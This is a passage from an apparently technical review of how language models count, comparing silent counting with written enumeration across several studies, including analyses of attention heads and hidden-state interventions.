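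### What limits the silent count in practice

One practical limit on counting is how many different tokens a model has to tell apart. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) compare the vocabulary size, m, with the number of dimensions in the hidden state, d. If d is at least m, every token can have its own dimension. Averaging then produces a histogram of the input, from which the model can read any token's count exactly. If m is larger, tokens have to share dimensions, so each one adds noise to the counts of others. Once m reaches 2d, the histogram method's error on some inputs grows at least as fast as √n, where n is the input length.

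A model can avoid the noise by attending only to copies of the token it is counting. If there are k copies, each gets an attention weight of about 1/k, and the feed-forward block has to turn 1/k back into k. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the block's width must grow in proportion to the length of the input to do this. When they trained small transformers to count, accuracy fell at about the point where the vocabulary size exceeded the dimension of the hidden state. Gemini and Gemma models also counted well with two symbols but worse with larger vocabularies.

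Large language models have far more tokens in their vocabularies than dimensions, which may well explain some errors on varied text. But it doesn't explain errors on Dai and Fan's rows of a single repeated symbol well, because those rows contain almost no different tokens to tell apart.

Barbero and colleagues identify a problem that does affect such rows. They compare an input with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If information about position fades with distance, the final hidden states for the two inputs get closer as the inputs grow, until the computer's number format can't distinguish them. The model must then give the same answer to both. In Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024, the difference was close to the limit of precision for rows of about 50 ones. Varying the digits delayed this, and in a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Some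 newer models silently count hundreds of items separated by commas, so the length at which the states become indistinguishable must differ between models.

The last limit comes from learning. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained transformers with up to four layers on rows of 1 to 50 items and tested them on rows of 51 to 100. The models output a running count at each item but did not read it back, so they were counting silently. Some also practised reciting the numbers up to 100. These models recited perfectly but got none of the longer counts right, much like the children who can say the number words but can't use them to count out a set.

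Chang and Bisk then put a starting number before each row, so the count might begin at 31 and run to 80. This taught the models to use the larger numbers without showing them more than 50 items. With four layers, the best runs scored between 46% and 99% on the longer rows, depending on how the model encoded position. The encoding that reached 99% failed when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows. Older recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one item to the next, counted the longer rows perfectly with a single layer.

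The small transformers transferred counting to a new symbol more easily than to larger sets. After learning to count b's up to 100 but a's only up to 50, four-layer models counted 51 to 100 a's with 69% to 100% accuracy.

### Text as recurrence

A recurrent network adds one to its count by combining its previous hidden state with the next item. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and never returns to a lower one during a forward pass. Later positions can attend to earlier hidden states, but attention in each layer uses only the output of the layer below, so the number of layers still limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence.

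Each token a model writes becomes input to its first layer on the next pass. Zhang and colleagues describe a cycle in which a hidden state produces one or more tokens, which then produce a new hidden state. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a written token as "a kind of recurrent state". If a model has just written "7" beside an item, it can start from that "7" and use all its layers again to find the next item and write "8".

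This also helps with precision. A hidden state may make 7 only slightly more likely than 8, but once the model has written "7", later passes have an exact symbol as input. The difference between "7" and "8" doesn't shrink as the list grows, unlike the difference between 7/n and 8/n. But a wrong "7" is just as exact, and later steps can build on the error.

Barbero and colleagues argue that writing out steps does not remove the collapse they found, and they are right about at least part of the task. A model copying a long run of identical a's must still determine after each one whether any are left. To stop in the right place, it has to distinguish a run of 50 from a run of 51. Distinct items, such as city names, avoid this problem because the model can find the last one it wrote in the original list and continue from there.

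### What the written items supply

Writing can help a model count in at least four ways, and a higher score doesn't show which of them was responsible.

Spelling a word out puts each letter in its own token, provided the model knows the spelling. This can help because the letters in a longer token aren't visible to the model, which has to learn from its training text that "str" contains an r. Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge token awareness, and without it even a perfect counter gets the wrong total. Tokenization is unlikely to explain every letter error, because Datta and colleagues could often read the correct letter count from a model's hidden states when its answer was wrong.

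Writing can also store the running count, so the model only has to add one to the last number it wrote. The items already written can show the model where to continue. Each token it writes also takes another forward pass, which gives the model more computation whatever the token is.

Different ways of writing out "strawberry" supply different combinations of these:

| Written text | Separate letters | Running count of r's | Place in the word | Extra passes |
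|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1. s, 2. t, 3. r … 10. y | Yes | No, it numbers all the letters | Yes | Yes |
| s 0, t 0, r 1 … y 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r, r, r | Only the r's | No | Barely, since the r's look alike | A few |
| A row of dots | No | No | No | Yes |

If a model spells the word without keeping a count, it still has to count the r's silently at the end. Its answer may improve anyway, because it is now counting separate letters. That would be evidence that the silent count had better input, but it wouldn't show that the model had used the text as a counter.

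### What is proved about written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate a counter machine if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the input's length. A counter machine reads its input one symbol at a time and updates stored numbers. Traces that grow only with the logarithm of the input's length add little power. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

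Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can keep solving more problems as they are allowed longer traces. For any reasonable step limit r(n) that is at least the input length n, raising the limit to r(n)^(1+ε) is enough to add solvable problems, for any ε > 0. For instance, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n.

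These proofs assume idealized transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the trace. Their attention divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and gives exactly zero to the rest, whereas attention in real models gives every position at least a little weight. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also prevents a position from attending to itself and uses a modified form of layer normalization. Most importantly, the theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

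They also don't show that a model has to write in order to count, since a single pass can count under similar assumptions. If writing makes a real model count better, this is more likely because the written procedure is easier to learn, needs less precision or gives the model clearer items to work on.

### The r's in "strawberry"

Suppose a model receives "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". If its hidden states record one r in the first token, none in the second and two in the third, the model only has to add 1 + 0 + 2 to get 3 without writing anything out. Zhang and colleagues also expect a large model to have enough layers to count this far internally.

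In writing, the model can spell each token and put the running count of r's beside every letter. The last two columns show what happens if it misspells "berry" as "bery":

| Token | Letter | Running count | Letter, with "bery" | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| str | s | 0 | s | 0 |
| str | t | 0 | t | 0 |
| str | r | 1 | r | 1 |
| aw | a | 1 | a | 1 |
| aw | w | 1 | w | 1 |
| berry | b | 1 | b | 1 |
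| berry | e | 1 | e | 1 |
| berry | r | 2 | r | 2 |
| berry | r | 3 | (missing) | – |
| berry | y | 3 | y | 2 |

Before the model writes the eighth letter in the correct version, the trace ends with "e 1". The model has to work out that it has reached the e of "berry" and write the next letter, r. It then compares that letter with the target, finds the 1 it wrote last, and writes 2. It doesn't have to count the r's in the whole word at once. The next step is the easiest to get wrong, because the model has to recognize that it has written only the first of two r's in a row.

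Even with the misspelling, every counting step is correct. The model goes through the letters it has written, visiting each one once, adds one at each r and reports the last number. It answers two because "bery" contains only one r. More careful counting wouldn't fix this, but the mistake is visible in the written word, which has nine letters instead of ten.

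## When does writing raise accuracy, and when does it not?

Writing the items out greatly raises accuracy when the items differ, but typically does little when they are all the same. Early experiments mostly used mixed items, so the method appeared to improve counting in general.

### Early comparisons

*Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun, Scales and colleagues, 2022) tested object counting. A typical question lists some possessions, such as fruits mixed with musical instruments, and asks how many are fruits. OpenAI's Codex model answered about 45% of the questions correctly when the prompt's worked examples gave only final answers, and about 93% when the examples first listed the relevant objects with their quantities and then added them up. The lists were short and every object had a name. Writing out the relevant objects also sorted the fruits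 from the instruments, so the gain didn't come from the tally alone.

In *LLM the Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2025) reached a similar conclusion about counting letters in words. They compared several ways to improve accuracy, including further training and worked examples in the prompt, and found that having the model reason before it answered was the most robust and efficient.

Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative of the early comparisons, because they varied the writing and the tokenization separately. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, random strings of a's and b's and asked for the number of one letter. One prompt demanded the result directly. The other told the model to go through the string, keep a counter and write out each step. Each string appeared in four formats: unseparated, with spaces, with commas, and with every letter in quotation marks between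 commas. Only the last format reliably makes each letter a token of its own, since a space or comma often merges with the letter beside it. These are the percentages of correct counts of the letter a, over 1,000 strings in each case, first without and then with written steps:

| Format | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseparated | 30.1 → 45.7 | 15.1 → 9.1 | 6.4 → 2.0 |
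| Spaces | 46.2 → 58.4 | 16.1 → 24.9 | 7.5 → 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 → 55.4 | 19.4 → 38.6 | 10.2 → 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 → 96.8 | 15.8 → 81.6 | 7.9 → 56.1 |

For strings of 20 to 30 letters, separating the letters barely changed the model's accuracy when it counted the a's silently, which stayed between 15 and 20% in every format. When the model wrote out its count, separating the letters raised accuracy from 9.1% to 81.6%. The model therefore needed both the separate letters and the written steps, and better input to the silent count can't explain the improvement.

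On unseparated strings, writing raised accuracy for short strings and lowered it for longer ones, with some exceptions. To write a step for each letter, the model first has to spell out tokens such as "abba", and a long string gives it many chances to misspell them. In strings of e's and z's with 20 to 30 letters, writing lowered accuracy on e from 19.8% to 12.2% but raised it on z from 11.7% to 22.1%.

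The accuracy of written counting also depended somewhat on the letter. With separated letters, GPT-4o mini usually counted b's more accurately than a's and z's more accurately than e's. In strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e, its written accuracy was 61.6% for z, 60.2% for b, 54.1% for r and 51.9% for e. A procedure that treated all items alike would not show this pattern. Zhang and colleagues suspect that common letters carry more distracting associations from the training text.

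String format also affected a stronger model's accuracy. With the same written procedure, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly counted the a's in strings of 30 to 40 letters 50.6% of the time when the letters were unseparated and 91.4% of the time when commas separated them. Full separation gave a slightly lower 87.3%, possibly because the extra punctuation made the traces longer. Zhang and colleagues did not test this model without written steps, so its results show how tokenization affects a written count but not how much the writing helped.

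### Large gains on distinct records

Two studies from 2026 compare thinking mode with immediate answers on a much larger scale, and their results look contradictory.

In their long-passage task, Shan and colleagues made every record in a passage different by never repeating a city or a score. They took the cities from a list of 100 and inserted the records at random sentence boundaries. They tested 14 counts up to 20 at eight passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens, with 30 passages for each combination, and used the same passages with thinking on and off. With thinking off, they told the model to answer with a single line giving the total. With thinking on, they told it to reason concisely, without repeating or restarting, and to stop once it had the count.

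The comparison covered 12 model groups. In ten, the same weights ran in both modes. The other two, from the GLM and Ministral families, paired an ordinary model with a separately trained reasoning model. Only exact answers counted as right, and unreadable replies counted as errors.

Thinking raised average accuracy in all 12 groups, by 28 to 63 percentage points. Qwen3-14B gained the most, from 35.5% to 98.6%, and the Ministral pair gained the least, from 50.1% to 78.1%. The gain was larger when there were more records to count. In 1,000-token passages, median accuracy without thinking fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

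Shan and colleagues fit this pattern with two simple formulas. For immediate answers, they treat the model's internal estimate as the true count N plus random noise whose spread grows in proportion to N. The answer is right if the estimate rounds to N:

P(right, immediate) = 2Φ(1/(2Nσ)) − 1

Here σ is the noise for a single record and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For thinking, they treat the count as N steps that each fail independently with probability γ, plus a chance α of failing for some reason unrelated to the count:

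P(right, thinking) = (1 − α)(1 − γ)^N

If σ is 0.1, γ is 1% and α is zero, immediate answers are right 90% of the time for three records, 38% for ten and 20% for twenty. Answers after thinking are right 97%, 90% and 82% of the time. Errors accumulate in both modes, but a 1% chance of a slip at each step lowers accuracy much less than noise that soon exceeds the gap between neighbouring numbers.

On counts left out of the fitting, the thinking formula predicted the median accuracies to within about 4 percentage points and the immediate formula to within about 15. Shan and colleagues fitted γ to final answers and did not observe the individual steps, so the thinking formula's good fit doesn't prove that the steps fail independently.

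Longer passages make each step less reliable. When Shan and colleagues extended the test to 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy with thinking fell from 98.0% over the shorter range to 72.7% over the whole range, still far above its 29.1% without thinking. Listing doesn't help when a passage contains only one record, and at 100,000 tokens thinking lowered accuracy in that case. Qwen3-32B was right on 22 of 30 such passages when it answered immediately, but on only 14 when it thought first. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, it used up its 4,096 tokens before giving an answer.

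Even with thinking mode off, an instruction to list the items was enough to produce most of these gains. Shan and colleagues told two models to list each city and score after a dash, without numbering the items, and then report the total. On 300 passages of about 10,000 tokens, each with one to ten records, Qwen3-8B got both the list and the total right 297 times and Gemma-4-E4B 229 times. Neither model had been right on any of ten test passages with ten records when it had to answer at once.

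### No typical gain on identical items

Dai and Fan tested 90 models whose thinking can be switched on or off. They ran each model on rows of identical items with thinking off and with thinking at medium effort. Some providers ignore the switch, so Dai and Fan checked how many reasoning tokens each model had used. They excluded eight models that had reasoned in both settings and five that had reasoned in neither, which left 77 valid pairs.

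Each pair compared thinking on with thinking off, using the same rows, the same instruction to return only an integer, and the same limit of 8,192 tokens. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with thinking on. Half of the changes fell between a loss of three items and a gain of seven, which is within the variation between repeated scans for most models. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

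The token limit could have hidden a benefit, because 16 of the thinking models ran out of tokens before they began to give wrong answers. Dai and Fan retested these models with four times as many tokens, and the median change across all 77 pairs rose only from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still had no firm upper limit, so the true effect for those models may be larger, but the others would keep the median near zero even then.

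Several models appear in both studies, so the disagreement can't be due only to the choice of models. For example, on Shan and colleagues' records, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 45.3% to 96.5% and Gemma-4-26B-A4B's from 51.8% to 93.1%. On the other study's identical items, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's capacity from 25 to 28. Gemma's capacity was 83 without thinking, but with thinking it began to run out of tokens at about 40 items, even with the larger allowance.

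Shan and colleagues report accuracy on no more than 20 records, whereas Dai and Fan look for the length at which a model fails. This difference doesn't explain why Dai and Fan found no benefit from writing. An accuracy test on short lists can miss a benefit, because a model that can silently count 50 identical items has nothing to gain from writing on a row of 20. Dai and Fan's measure has no such ceiling, so any model that could count further by writing than it could silently would have scored higher.

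### Something to attach the number to

Dai and Fan attribute the difference to anchors, which are written items that mark the model's place in the text. If a trace on the city records has reached "14. Lisbon", the model can find Lisbon in the passage and continue from there. It can also check its list to see whether it has already counted a city. After writing "14. a" for a row of a's, the model would have to recount the first fourteen to find its place.

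If this is right, thinking models should be able to carry out long procedures as long as each step has an anchor. Dai and Fan tested three thinking models on four control tasks:

- In the lookup task, the model finds one entry in a table of words and numbers.
- A pointer chain consists of shuffled links, each saying that one word points to another. The model follows them from word to word and reports the number attached to the last.
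- For a running total, the model starts from a given number and applies a list of additions and subtractions in order.
- The automaton is a machine with four states and a table that says how each input word changes the state. The model reads a stream of words and reports the final state.

All three models answered the lookup task perfectly for tables of up to 1,000 entries. The next table compares their limits on the other tasks with their counting capacities. Dai and Fan stopped these tests at 320 steps, so "320+" means the model had not reached its limit.

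| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Pointer chain | 299 | 320+ | 320+ |
| Running total | 320+ | 320+ | 276 |
| Automaton | 320+ | 320+ | 320+ |

For Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, these results rule out a general inability to carry out a hundred or more steps in order. The running total is especially close to counting because the model must update a number at every line. The arithmetic is harder than adding one, yet Claude Sonnet 5 made almost no errors in 320 updates.

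Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't fit so well. Its running total broke down at 276 updates, earlier than its count of identical items, and the other tests ended before they reached its counting capacity. The control tasks also have no comparison with thinking off, so they show that thinking models can do long anchored tasks, but not that writing makes this possible.

In a further experiment, for comparison, Dai and Fan placed four coloured objects at four locations, listed a series of swaps between locations, and asked where one of the objects ended up. Of the 13 models tested both with and without thinking, 12 could follow more swaps with thinking. The median increase was 4.6-fold, compared with 1.07-fold for counting in the same models. GPT-5.2 could follow 4 swaps when it answered immediately and at least 700 when it thought first, while its counting capacity rose only from 113 to 152.

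The best evidence for the anchor explanation is that writing helps the same models on one task and barely helps on the other. The size of the effect is uncertain because many of the thinking runs ended without a clear limit. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a firm result in both modes, and it followed 46 swaps in each.

The swap task also shows that an anchor doesn't have to be unique. Four locations allow only six different swaps, so each one appears many times in a history of several hundred swaps. The place of a line such as "Swap the objects in B and C" in the list can therefore be identified only from the lines around it.

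### Results that anchors do not explain

Dai and Fan's own copying test is hard to reconcile with their account. They asked two models to copy rows of identical items exactly, without counting the items. Claude Sonnet 5 copied rows of up to 448 items, five times its counting capacity, and Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420.

Dai and Fan say that copying is easier because the model can look back at the original with every token it writes. But the model still has to stop at the right place in a row of identical a's, and whatever lets it do so should also let it number the items as it copies. So missing anchors alone can't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 stops counting at 89. Perhaps inserting numbers disrupts the uniform pattern that makes copying possible, but Dai and Fan don't report testing numbered copies.

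The surrounding letters can serve as anchors in two-letter strings, so the gains there need not be another exception, even though one separated "a" is the same as the next. If a and b are equally common, two runs of ten letters match by chance about once in a thousand times. A string of 30 letters contains 21 such runs, which form 210 pairs, so the last ten letters a model has copied will usually occur in only one place. A row of a's has no such anchors, because every run of ten is the same.

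Writing also lets the model sort the letters, as it did with the fruits and instruments. In Dai and Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini silently counted up to 25 identical a's separated by commas. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it had to count the a's among b's in strings of 20 to 30 letters with the same separator, and its silent answers were right only 19% of the time. The totals were within its range, so much of what it lacked must have been a reliable way to select the a's, which it gains by writing down whether each letter matches the target.

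The most serious exceptions are models that count identical items better with thinking on. Four DeepSeek models from the V3.1 and V3.2 series could silently count only 10 to 15 items. With thinking on and the larger token allowance, they reached at least 70 to 84. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later model, went from 36 to 121. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models gained 64% and 113% when Dai and Fan ran them locally, and in their traces the models went through the row again with periodic subtotals. Writing can evidently help a model keep count across dozens of items that have no anchors.

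### Length, prompt and weak silent counts

Alternatively, the length of the list may matter more than the kind of item. Zhang and colleagues found their largest gains on strings of no more than 40 letters, and Shan and colleagues tested lists of no more than 20 records. The DeepSeek results show that writing items out can raise accuracy at those lengths even when the items are identical. If so, the benefit might disappear for any kind of item once the list is long enough.

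In Zhang and colleagues' data, accuracy on written counts falls with length, and faster than a constant error rate per letter would predict. GPT-4o mini was right on 96.8% of separated strings of 10 to 20 letters. If the risk per letter had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 93% for strings of 30 to 40 letters, but it was 56.1%. The model may be more likely to lose its place as strings get longer, although longer traces could cause other problems too.

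Length can't be the whole explanation, because the anchored control tasks ran to about 300 steps without a collapse. The effect of length probably depends on anchors. In many models, a written count stays accurate for dozens of items without anchors, but it can stay accurate for hundreds with them.

The studies also used different prompts, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt. On strings of 30 to 40 separated letters, GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly 7.9% of the time without written steps. A general instruction to think step by step raised this to 34.9%, and an instruction to write out a counter at each step raised it to 56.1%. With only the general instruction, the model sometimes left the counter out, for example by noting whether each letter matched without updating a total.

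Dai and Fan let their models choose how to count in thinking mode, so their result does not show how instructing a model to write a list would affect its accuracy on identical items. They say they have found no prompt that raises capacity, but the only other change they describe was putting thousands of tokens of neutral text before the task.

Their thinking models, however, were already writing at length. In six representative cases, the traces used between 9 and 230 tokens per item, whereas writing out the row once would take three or four. In many of them, the model went through the row several times, in groups, with subtotals and checks. A stricter instruction might have saved tokens and prevented some loops, but it would not have given the model a better way to find the thirty-seventh "a".

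Some models wrote out their counting even with thinking off, despite the instruction, which makes the two settings more alike than they should be. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 51% of the replies in its scans were something other than a bare integer. This weakens the comparison for a few models, but such replies were too rare overall to produce a median of zero.

The remaining explanation is that writing helps models whose silent counting is weak, whatever the items are. This fits the DeepSeek models and also the two gpt-oss models, whose hidden states gave the noisiest counts of the six models Dai and Fan examined. It would also explain much of Shan and colleagues' result, since silent counts of scattered records fail early. But weak silent counting doesn't guarantee a gain. With thinking on, GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 31 items to 27, and Qwen3.5-9B fell from 35 to 26.

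The results make most sense if written counting is a separate procedure from silent counting, with its own limit. Writing then raises accuracy when its limit is higher than the silent one. When the items are distinct, anchors raise the written limit, and anything that makes the items hard to find or sort lowers the silent limit, so both effects favour writing. Neither effect applies to a row of identical items, and there the typical model's two limits are close together. The reason is unclear, but a model without anchors may use its silent count to determine when to end the written list.

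A direct test would give the same models rows of identical items and rows of distinct items, matched in length, and have them answer immediately, think freely or write a numbered list. None of these studies includes all of those conditions.

### Listing without being asked

A person who can count will usually start counting when a set is too large to judge at a glance. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) tested whether five models do the same. They asked the models to count the items in lists of letters and words, or to produce such lists, and varied how explicitly the prompt asked for a counting procedure. Some of the models could count step by step when the prompt told them to, but none did so spontaneously when it only asked how many items there were.

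A model that can count by writing items out, but doesn't do so when asked for a number, resembles children who can recite the number words and point to objects but take a handful when asked for five. The comparison has limits, because a chatbot's brief answers may come from training on user preferences, which could have taught it to give a number without the working.

With distinct records, however, models in thinking mode commonly made a list, even though Shan and colleagues' standard prompt called for concise reasoning and did not mention one. In the traces used to study attention, the researchers found numbers beside the city names for 15 of 20 sets of passages with Qwen3-8B and 19 of 20 with Gemma-4-E4B. The models used a suitable method without being told to, although thinking mode already required them to write something.

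The more telling cases are models that could have answered immediately and were told to. Dai and Fan's prompt allowed only an integer, but they found step-by-step counting or explanation in 1,401 of 45,287 replies, about 3%. Replies that broke the format were concentrated at lengths beyond those the models could count.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the change most clearly. Dai and Fan ran it with thinking off and a limit of 128 tokens, so any reply that counted in prose was cut off and scored as wrong. The model's apparent capacity dropped to between 39 and 65 items, depending on the answer format, because it began to write out its counting at that point. It did this in 400 of 460 replies when the prompt asked for a bare integer. When it had enough tokens to finish, its capacity was 320 items or more.

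So at least one model answers short rows directly and starts to enumerate longer ones, against its instructions. This is close to what Karen Wynn's counters did. We don't know whether the model switches where its silent count would have failed, because it stopped giving silent answers at that point. A long row might also trigger a learned style of reply unrelated to how reliable the silent count is.

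A model can also write that it will count items without writing them out. Given 55 items, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it would count them one by one, then immediately gave the correct total.

### Counting down while writing

A model also has to count when it writes a text of a set length. If a user asks for exactly 50 words, the model must keep track of how many it has written. Models often miss the target by a wide margin.

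To produce text of an exact length, Xie and Lee (2025) have the model write countdown markers in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*. The model puts the number of words still to come next to each word until it reaches the end, and software can then remove the numbers. On a benchmark of instructions with length limits, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 met the exact target less than 30% of the time with an ordinary prompt and more than 95% of the time with the countdown.

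The anchor explanation predicts that this should work well. The model writes each word and its number together, so it never has to match a number to an item elsewhere in the input. To write the next marker, it only has to read the previous one and subtract one. The markers also show how much room is left, so the model can finish its last sentence in time.

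## What happens inside the model while it enumerates?

To list scattered records, a model has to keep finding the next one and keep track of how far it has got. Shan and colleagues looked for the mechanisms behind both in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used passages of about 10,000 tokens and compared the models' attention and hidden states with thinking on and off.

### Looking up one record at a time

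With thinking off, the model has to gather what it needs by the token just before its answer. At that token, some attention heads spread their weight over many records at once. Shan and colleagues express the spread as an effective number of records,

n_eff = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

where pⱼ is record j's share of the attention that the head gives to records. A head that divides this attention equally among ten records has an effective number of 10, and a head that attends to only one record has an effective number of 1. In the 32 Qwen heads that retrieved most broadly, the effective number averaged 81% of the records in the passage. In the top six Gemma heads, it averaged 80%.

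Switching these heads off at the answer changed Qwen's count by an average of 54.5% of the true number and Gemma's by 24.7%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers changed Qwen's count by only 4% and Gemma's by 6%.

With thinking on, attention narrows to one record at a time and moves forward as the model lists them. In one ten-record trace, a Qwen head gave 92% of its record attention to the third record just before the model listed it. The corresponding figures for the fourth and fifth records were 89% and 90%.

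Shan and colleagues then tested whether the models need these lookup heads. Just before the last item of a list, they switched off 128 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and 6 of the 56 Gemma heads that can attend to the whole passage. Normally, Qwen wrote the correct last city in all ten test cases and Gemma in eight. Without the lookup heads, Qwen wrote it in four and Gemma in none, so failures rose by 60 and 80 percentage points. Switching off random heads raised failures by only 10 and 7 points.

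The final totals are less specific evidence about the lookup heads. Both models got all ten totals right with these heads and all ten wrong without them. But removing random heads also caused errors in 37% of Qwen's totals and 57% of Gemma's. The heads stayed off while the model finished its trace, so removing them could have affected the total in several ways.

The two models differ in how much they depend on a single head. In Gemma, switching off one head in layer 30 reduced the correct next cities to one in ten. Qwen still found the next city at least nine times out of ten with 64 heads switched off. When the researchers switched off only a few Qwen heads, some heads in later layers attended more to the next record, so these later heads may have taken over the lookup. The researchers did not test whether this extra attention preserved Qwen's accuracy.

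Ten cases per model is a small sample, but a related task with more cases gave similar results. Shan and colleagues mixed city and flower records in one passage and asked for the number of records in one category. Qwen named the right next record 16.5% of the time with 128 lookup heads turned off, compared with 91.3% with random heads turned off. Gemma did so 17.6% of the time with eight lookup heads turned off, compared with 53.6% with random heads turned off.

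### How clearly the hidden states mark the model's place

Shan and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could read the running index (the number of items so far) from the hidden states. The classifier averages the states for each index from one to ten, then assigns a new state to the index with the nearest average. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

On 30 passages with ten records each, the classifier identified the index correctly 98% of the time from Qwen's states at the ends of the items in its trace. With thinking off, it was right only 46% of the time from the states at the ends of the original records. Those record states still contain a rough count. A linear regression on them predicted the index well (R² of 0.91), and the average states for the ten indices lay in order along a curve. But individual states varied so much around these averages that neighbouring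 indices overlapped.

The 98% overstates the effect of writing items out. Shan and colleagues chose those 30 passages because Qwen's traces for them were correct, complete and numbered in the same format. A state at the end of "7. Lisbon – 84" may reveal the index because the model has just written a 7. Across all traces, accuracy was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma, compared with 46% and 40% for the silent states. In unnumbered traces of ten items, it was 70% for Qwen and 48% for Gemma. Writing therefore seems to make the index clearer even without numerals, though only slightly in Gemma. Some of that gain may come from position, since items with a higher index also appear later in the text.

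The states that mark the model's place in a trace depend little on what it is listing. A classifier trained on city traces was right 59% of the time on Qwen's city traces, 59% on flowers and 56% on animals. For Gemma, the figures were 72%, 71% and 72%. The silent count depends more on the kind of item. When the classifier predicted the total from the state just before a silent answer, switching from cities to flowers reduced its accuracy from 67% to 50% in Qwen and from 58% to 43% in Gemma.

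This resembles Gelman and Gallistel's abstraction principle, under which a counting procedure applies to any kind of item. But it is weak evidence that the model has such a procedure, because many of the traces contained numerals, which are the same whether the model is listing cities or flowers.

### Moving the model to another place in its list

A classifier can decode an index from the model's hidden states even if the model never uses that index. To test whether the hidden states guide the list, Shan and colleagues moved them from one item to another and observed how the model continued.

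They used traces without numbers to remove the most obvious cue. Qwen sometimes wrote such traces without being told to. They told Gemma to start each line with "FOUND:" and not to number the records or mention how many it had found. Every passage contained ten records.

Suppose the fifth, sixth and seventh records are about Oslo, Rome and Delhi, and the model has just listed Oslo. At one middle layer, the researchers replace the hidden states of the Oslo item with those from the Rome item in an ordinary run. The text still ends with Oslo. If the model relies on the text, it will write Rome next, but if it relies on the hidden states, it will skip Rome and write Delhi.

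Qwen continued from the later place in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers put an item's own states back in place as a control, Qwen skipped in none of its 30 trials and Gemma in two. The effect lasted without further intervention. After a successful skip, the following city was right in 24 of 24 Qwen trials and 20 of 21 Gemma trials.

The skip does not depend on thinking mode. When thinking was off and the models were told to write a bulleted list without numbers, it occurred in 25 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma.

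Moving states in the other direction usually made the models repeat themselves. If the model had listed Rome and received the states from Oslo, it usually wrote Rome again, in 29 of 30 trials for Qwen and 22 of 30 for Gemma. Gemma then continued with the right city in 18 of 22 cases, but Qwen did so in only 5 of 29. Shan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that repeating a city may prompt Qwen to recheck or restart its list. If so, the visible text still influences the model after the states have changed its place in the list.

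These experiments show that the hidden states of the latest item help determine where the list continues, but not that those states hold a number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the moved states "jointly carry count information and record content". The states from the Rome item could encode "six records done" or "the last record was Rome", and either would lead the model to continue with Delhi. If the records are all distinct, the last record is enough to determine the next one, so the model doesn't need to keep track of how many it has listed.

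The total the model reports could help distinguish a bookmark from a counter. A model that skips Rome lists only nine cities, so a total of ten would suggest that the researchers had moved a count as well as a bookmark. However, they scored only the cities that came next, not the total. Another test would take the states from a different passage, in which the sixth record is about a city that the current passage never mentions. If the model still went on to the seventh record, that would suggest a counter, because a bookmark would have nothing to point to in the current passage.

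Identical items avoid this problem, because a state taken from one apple has no distinctive content that could mark the model's place. In Dai and Fan's study of silent counting, three models sometimes continued exactly from a tally copied from another row. That is better evidence of an internal counter, but those models weren't writing a list.

Dai and Fan also found that a trace can undo a change to the hidden states. They gave Gemma-4-26b a short history of objects swapping places and replaced the states of the last swap with those from a different history. When the model answered immediately, its answers moved toward the other history in 28 to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13 to 39% in a control. With thinking on, the model reread the swaps in its trace and reached the original answer in 38 of 39 cases. A model can therefore rebuild a state by writing out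 its work when the text contains enough information, but a row of identical items contains much less information than a list of swaps.

### Writing the next numeral

In a numbered list, the model also has to write "8" after "7". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads in several older models that can do this. They turn a member of an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2".

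Gould and colleagues looked for attention heads that, given one item in a sequence, favour the next. They passed one token at a time through a head and checked which token its output favoured, using eight kinds of sequence, including the numerals up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. A head qualified if it favoured the correct successor over every other member of the same sequence for more than half of the tokens. The team found such heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that one head in GPT-2 Small favoured the next number word 91% of the time, compared with an average of 3% across all heads.

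Gould and colleagues found that the head's inputs for "2", "32", "February" and "second" in Pythia-1.4B share a component that corresponds to the remainder after division by ten. There are ten such components, one for each final digit. When the researchers subtracted the component for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth".
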